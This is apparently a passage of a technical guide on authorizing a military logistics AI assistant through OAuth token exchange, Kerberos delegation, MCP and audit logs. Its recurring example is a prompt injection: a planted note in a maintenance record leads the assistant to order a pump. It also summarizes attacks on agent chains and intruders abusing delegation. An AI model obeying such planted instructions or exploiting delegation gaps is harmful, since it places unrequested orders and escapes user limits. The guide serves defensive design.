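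Sending both tokens does not guarantee delegation. The identity provider decides whether to name both parties in the new token, and many programs ignore fields they do not recognise. An agency should therefore decode a sample token to look for the "act" field, then check that the records system logs both names.

Products from different vendors may also handle the field differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent the acting party across token types. The draft proposes one, but it is an individual proposal, and the April version expired on November 1.

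### What the user, the agent and the task all allow

A call should succeed only if it is within the user's permissions, the agent's permissions and the limits of the current task. In set notation, where ∩ means what the sets have in common:

```
effective permission = user ∩ agent ∩ task
```

The sample token has fields for the user ("sub"), the agent ("act") and the task ("scope"). RFC 8693 provides these fields but does not prescribe this rule, so the identity provider and the target systems have to apply it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives a reason to keep the user's limits separate from the organisation's. A user may request something the organisation prohibits, or may have no right to use a tool the organisation offers.

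The table applies the rule to the mechanic and supply officer of unit 17. In the last three rows, T-204's record contains a planted note with an instruction for the assistant to order a pump, although the user asked only about the truck's history.

| Call | User allows it | Agent allows it | Task allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic requests T-204's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
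| Mechanic requests a unit 23 record | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Planted order, mechanic logged in | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Planted order, supply officer logged in, no task limit | Yes | Yes | No limit set | Allowed |
| Planted order, supply officer logged in, read-only task | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Naming the user in the token stops both of the mechanic's improper calls, but stopping the planted order in the supply officer's case requires a task limit that excludes ordering. The runtime must set that limit before the model reads the maintenance record. If the officer did ask for a part, the task must include ordering, and only a check on the call's arguments can catch a wrong quantity or delivery address.

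The rule also limits what an intruder can do. The assistant's account may still have an upper limit of 80 permissions, but a token for the mechanic covers at most one of them and a token for the officer at most two. An intruder who controls the runtime can use the authority of everyone logged in. If those users are ten mechanics and five supply officers, all from different units, the intruder gets 20 permissions. This limit holds only if the identity provider refuses to issue a token for a user who has not logged in.

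An assistant that follows the rule on every user's call never has more privilege than its user, so it satisfies AC-6(8) even on the wider reading. But the rule also blocks intended exceptions, such as letting a user see how many units have reported a certain fault without seeing their records. The agency could provide that count through a separate tool that has its own account and returns only the total.

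### Why an agent cannot pass on a Common Access Card login

Most DoD users log in with a Common Access Card, whose chip signs data without releasing the private key. When the mechanic connects to the assistant's website, the card signs data unique to that connection. The assistant can then identify the mechanic but has no credential to present to the records system, because the signature works only on that connection.

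This is good security, since a hijacked assistant on a server cannot collect its users' keys. The protection is weaker if the agent runs on the mechanic's own computer. While the card is in the reader and unlocked, software running under the mechanic's account can often use it to sign. The agent can then log in to other systems as the mechanic, with all the mechanic's permissions.

For an agent on a server, the mechanic usually uses the card once, to prove possession of it to the identity provider. The provider then issues a token that the runtime can exchange. The records system no longer receives the card's certificate, so it has to rely on the provider to have checked it.

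Kerberos, the login protocol in Microsoft's Active Directory, is another option on many internal networks. The mechanic logs in to Windows with the card and receives a ticket, which the browser uses to get a second ticket for the assistant. With constrained delegation, the assistant can present that second ticket to the domain controller (the server that issues tickets) and request a third, for the records system, in the mechanic's name. The domain controller issues it only if an administrator has listed the records system as a permitted target.

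Constrained delegation enforces the mechanic's permissions, but it is closer to impersonation because the records application usually receives only the mechanic's identity. Windows can log the service that requested the ticket. The ticket isn't limited to the task, so the assistant can do everything the mechanic can do in that system. It also lasts ten hours by default, compared with ten minutes for the sample token.

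Kerberos protocol transition needs particular care because it lets the assistant request a ticket in a user's name without first receiving one from that user. This helps when people log in to the assistant by a method other than Kerberos, but it also lets someone who hijacks the runtime act as almost any user at the permitted targets, including people who have never opened the assistant. Administrators can exempt sensitive accounts from delegation.

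| The target system accepts | What the assistant can present | Does the application see the assistant? | Can the credential limit the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens | An exchanged token | Yes, if it reads the "act" field | Yes |
| Kerberos tickets | A ticket in the mechanic's name | Usually not | No |
| Only the user's own card | Nothing | No | No |
| Only a password or API key | The assistant's own key | Yes, but it does not see the mechanic | No |

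Older systems often fall into the last two rows. If a system accepts only the card, the assistant can give the mechanic a link to open the record personally. If a system accepts only a password or key, the runtime has to compare each request with the mechanic's permissions, using the compensating control described above for AC-6(8).

Some older web applications accept a username that a trusted proxy adds to each request. The assistant could pass the mechanic's username this way, but it would be unsigned. Anyone who can reach the application without the proxy can claim to be any user, so the agency has to block every other route to the application.

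### Choosing whose identity to use

For work that no user requested, such as the overnight stock check, the assistant has to use its own account, and the sponsor is responsible for the job. That account should be able to read parts stock and nothing else.

An agent can alternate between working independently and acting for a user, which South lists among the complications for agent identity. The logistics assistant could use the wrong authority as a result. If a token exchange fails during the mechanic's request and the runtime is written to retry under the assistant's own account, the mechanic gets whatever that account can read, and nobody notices because the answer looks normal. The agency can prevent this by running the overnight job as a separate program and keeping its key where the interactive assistant cannot read it.

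Using only the user's identity makes sense for an agent on the user's own computer, or when the target system accepts nothing else. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. A physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do everything a physician can. The patient's file includes a video assessment, which the agent cannot process, so it recommends a diagnosis from the text alone. With information about this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

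A combined identity is the best default when a user is present and the target system supports it. South and colleagues say that a service should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, acts for a specific person, and has permission for the specific action. They propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with credentials that also describe the agent and its limitations. The sample token covers the person and the permission, but it identifies the assistant only by name. The records system would need a register or an extra field to determine that the name belongs to an AI agent.

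Some tasks continue after the user who started them logs out. For example, the supply officer might ask the assistant to order filters every Monday. Under RFC 8693, the identity provider can issue a refresh token for such cases, which the assistant can use to get a new access token each week. If the officer moves to another unit, the next order should not go through just because the refresh token is still valid. The identity provider has to check the officer's status at each renewal, and the ordering system has to check the officer's current permissions. If the unit wants the orders to continue, a new officer can take them over.

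Expiry times alone do not solve this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes a token's lifetime from a task's, because a token can remain valid after the task is complete or expire partway through. A workflow system could notify the identity provider when the task ends, and the provider could then refuse to renew the token.

Shared conversations are harder still, because OAuth and OpenID Connect were built around individual users, and South found no popular protocol for an agent that serves several people at once. Suppose the mechanics of units 17 and 18 share a chat channel with the assistant. If the mechanic from unit 17 asks about T-204, a token in that mechanic's name allows the lookup, but posting the answer also shows it to the mechanic from unit 18. The assistant could post only information that everyone in the channel may read, but neither mechanic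 may read the other's maintenance records, so a private reply would be more useful.

### Chains of agents

The assistant may pass the search to a helper agent, which exchanges the assistant's token for one of its own. RFC 8693 can record both agents by placing one "act" field inside another:

```
"sub": "mechanic-17",
"act": { "sub": "search-helper",
         "act": { "sub": "logistics-assistant" } }
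```

The outer "act" field names the helper, which is the current actor, and the inner one names the assistant, which acted earlier. Jones and colleagues require the target system to base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and they describe earlier actors as "informational only".

A limit on the assistant can therefore stop applying at the next step. Suppose the supply officer is logged in and the assistant has a read-only token, but the helper's own permissions include ordering. If the helper requests the ordering scope and the identity provider grants it, the ordering system checks the officer and the helper, who may both order parts, and must ignore the assistant's name when deciding. To prevent this, the identity provider has to refuse any scope that the incoming token does not have.

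*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would make this checking compulsory. Systems would have to validate the whole chain, and no agent could pass on more authority than it held. An agency could also limit the chain's length. According to *AI Identity*, however, no production-ready standard lets every server along a chain trace the authority back to the original person and verify it. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes how the OAuth working group is reconsidering some of the protocol's long-standing assumptions, partly because agents now act with less direct human involvement.

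*Delegation Without Trust*, dated August 31, 2026, tested what happens when developers do not narrow authority along a chain. Its two authors work for VotalAI, which sells a security product for agents. They built a runtime in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides which actions are permitted. All four of their attacks on it succeeded: misusing an agent's legitimate authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions through planted text, and taking over a sub-agent.

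They then built a broker, a program that checks every tool call and issues a new token each time one agent delegates to another. Each new token allows no more than the last, expires soon, and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker stopped all four attacks, withstood 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

The test also measured how many of 8,100 possible actions a compromised sub-agent could reach in each of 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. It could reach all 8,100 with the shared token and 1.5 on average with the broker. These numbers follow largely from the design, because the shared token covered every action and the broker's tokens covered only the assigned subtask. The figure of 1.5 also depends on somebody having described the subtask correctly. If a token for the supply officer's lookup included ordering, the broker would allow the planted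 order.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4 on a laptop, so the calculations add almost nothing to the time a model needs. An identity provider elsewhere on the network would take longer to reach. The broker has not yet been connected to an agent framework or tested with a live model, and its code has not been released. The results show that the design can work, but not how hard it would be to add to an existing agent.

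### Forwarding tokens under the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to outside software. The assistant sends its tool call to an MCP server, a program that translates the call for the records system, which adds another party to the chain. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application, and that its trust relationships can cross organisational boundaries.

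The July 2026 revision of the protocol prohibits an MCP server from forwarding the token it receives from the agent, which would be the simplest way to pass on the mechanic's authority. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires the server to reject any token that was not meant for it. To call the records system, the MCP server needs a separate token from the authorization server that the records system trusts. Without these rules, a compromised stock server could use the token it received at the ordering system.

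The rule does not require the separate token to identify the mechanic. An MCP server could follow the rule and still call the records system under its own account, which has access to all 40 units. The MCP server would then be the confused deputy instead of the assistant. In October 2025, South reported that MCP had not fully standardised this second login and that developers often wrote their own. An agency can require the MCP server to use token exchange, presenting the token it received as the subject token and its own as the actor token. The token sent to the records system would then identify the mechanic as the subject, the MCP server as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one.

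Permissions can also accumulate during a session. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an agent that lacks a scope should request a new token that covers both the missing scope and those it requested before. This saves the user repeated approvals. But if the supply officer orders a part in the morning, the token for an afternoon lookup may still allow ordering, and a planted note could lead the agent to place an order. The runtime can avoid this by starting each task with a new token that has only the scopes the task needs.

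Authorization is optional in MCP, so these rules apply only where developers use them. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates directly with it should instead take its credentials from its environment, which often means a static key. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not implement the changes.

*Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet. More than 40 percent offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw. Servers inside a government network may be better or worse, so an agency should test each one before connecting an agent to it.

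*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension, stable since June 2026, that lets an organisation control through its identity provider which servers each person may use, based on group, role and other conditions. At login, the agent receives a grant from the identity provider and exchanges it for each server's access token. The user no longer has to approve every server separately, and cannot connect a personal account by mistake. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, so an agency that uses a different one needs to check for support. The extension controls only who can connect to a server, so the agency still needs checks on individual calls.

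### How much the existing standards cover

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviewed 89 sources, chosen from about 180, to find out which parts of the problem existing methods solve. It set seven requirements, including a traceable chain of authority, authority that narrows at each step, and tamper-resistant logs. Two authors independently rated ten families of methods against each requirement and initially disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings.

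Only two of the 70 ratings were "complete", and both are limited in scope. Capabilities received one for narrowing authority at each step, and sandboxes (restricted environments for running software) received the other for enforcement at the level of files and processes. OAuth and OpenID Connect did well on explicit delegation and expiry but got no credit for narrowing. *Delegation Without Trust* rated token exchange separately and gave it partial credit for narrowing. The difference is small in practice, because token exchange allows narrowing but leaves the agency to require it.

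The weakest area was cumulative access, where no method in the review could limit what an agent learns by combining permitted lookups. Suppose a headquarters planner may read each unit's records for repair work but should not compile a readiness report. The intersection rule would allow all 40 lookups, and the assistant could then count the trucks that are out of service. The ratings are judgments about published work, so an agency may have a solution that the review did not find.

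### What the logs have to record

Three controls in SP 800-53 determine whether an investigator can attribute an action to both the user and the agent. AU-3 covers what each log entry contains, AU-12 covers which parts of a system create entries, and AU-10 covers evidence that someone took an action and cannot credibly deny it. AU-3 and AU-12 are in all three civilian baselines, but AU-10 is only in the High baseline.

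Suppose the supply officer asked about T-204's history, no task limit was in place, and the planted note led the assistant to order a pump. The ordering system might record this:

| AU-3 requirement | Entry for the planted order |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Order placed for one hydraulic pump |
| Time | 14:03:20 UTC |
| Location | Ordering system |
| Source | The assistant's server |
| Outcome | Accepted |
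| Associated identities | Supply officer, unit 17; logistics assistant |

AU-3 calls for audit records to include the identity of any individuals or other entities associated with the event. An assessor might accept an entry with only one name, so the security plan should require both the user's and the assistant's. When the assistant impersonates the user, the ordering system never receives the assistant's name and so cannot record it.

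This entry, though complete, would look the same if the officer had asked for the pump. The runtime therefore needs its own log of the officer's question, the records the model read, the tool calls it wrote, and the decision on each call. Kotz describes comments to NIST in which two cybersecurity and identity coalitions ask for a clear distinction between human intent and agent execution. The runtime's log would show the officer's question about history, then T-204's record, then an order nobody had requested.

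The investigator also has to match entries in the two logs. If the assistant's 2,000 daily questions arrive over eight hours, they come about 14 seconds apart, so the investigator could match an entry to the wrong question if the logs' clocks differ by a minute. Recording the token's identifier in both logs prevents such mismatches. If one token covers several calls, each call needs an identifier too.

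AU-12 lets the agency choose which components create log entries, so the agency should make sure to include the runtime, along with the identity provider, any MCP servers and the target systems. An enhancement, AU-12(1), requires the agency to combine entries from the components it chooses into one trail ordered by time, but only the High baseline includes it. The assistant should not be able to change any of these logs, because an intruder could use the assistant to erase the evidence. A log that contains the full text of maintenance records needs the same protection as the records, so it may be better to store only their reference numbers.

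Many organisations cannot yet trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Strata in which only 28 percent could do so.

AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed actions the agency specifies. The assistant's signature on an order cannot show that the officer wanted the pump, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that more cryptography cannot show this either. It suggests involving a person in consequential actions as one remedy.

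The Common Access Card is useful here because the assistant cannot copy its key. For an expensive order, the ordering system could show the officer the part, quantity, price and delivery address on a page the assistant does not control, and have the officer sign them with the card. The system would keep the signature with the order as evidence that the officer's card was used to approve it. The officer could still sign without reading, especially if the requests were frequent, so the agency should reserve this step for orders above a set value.
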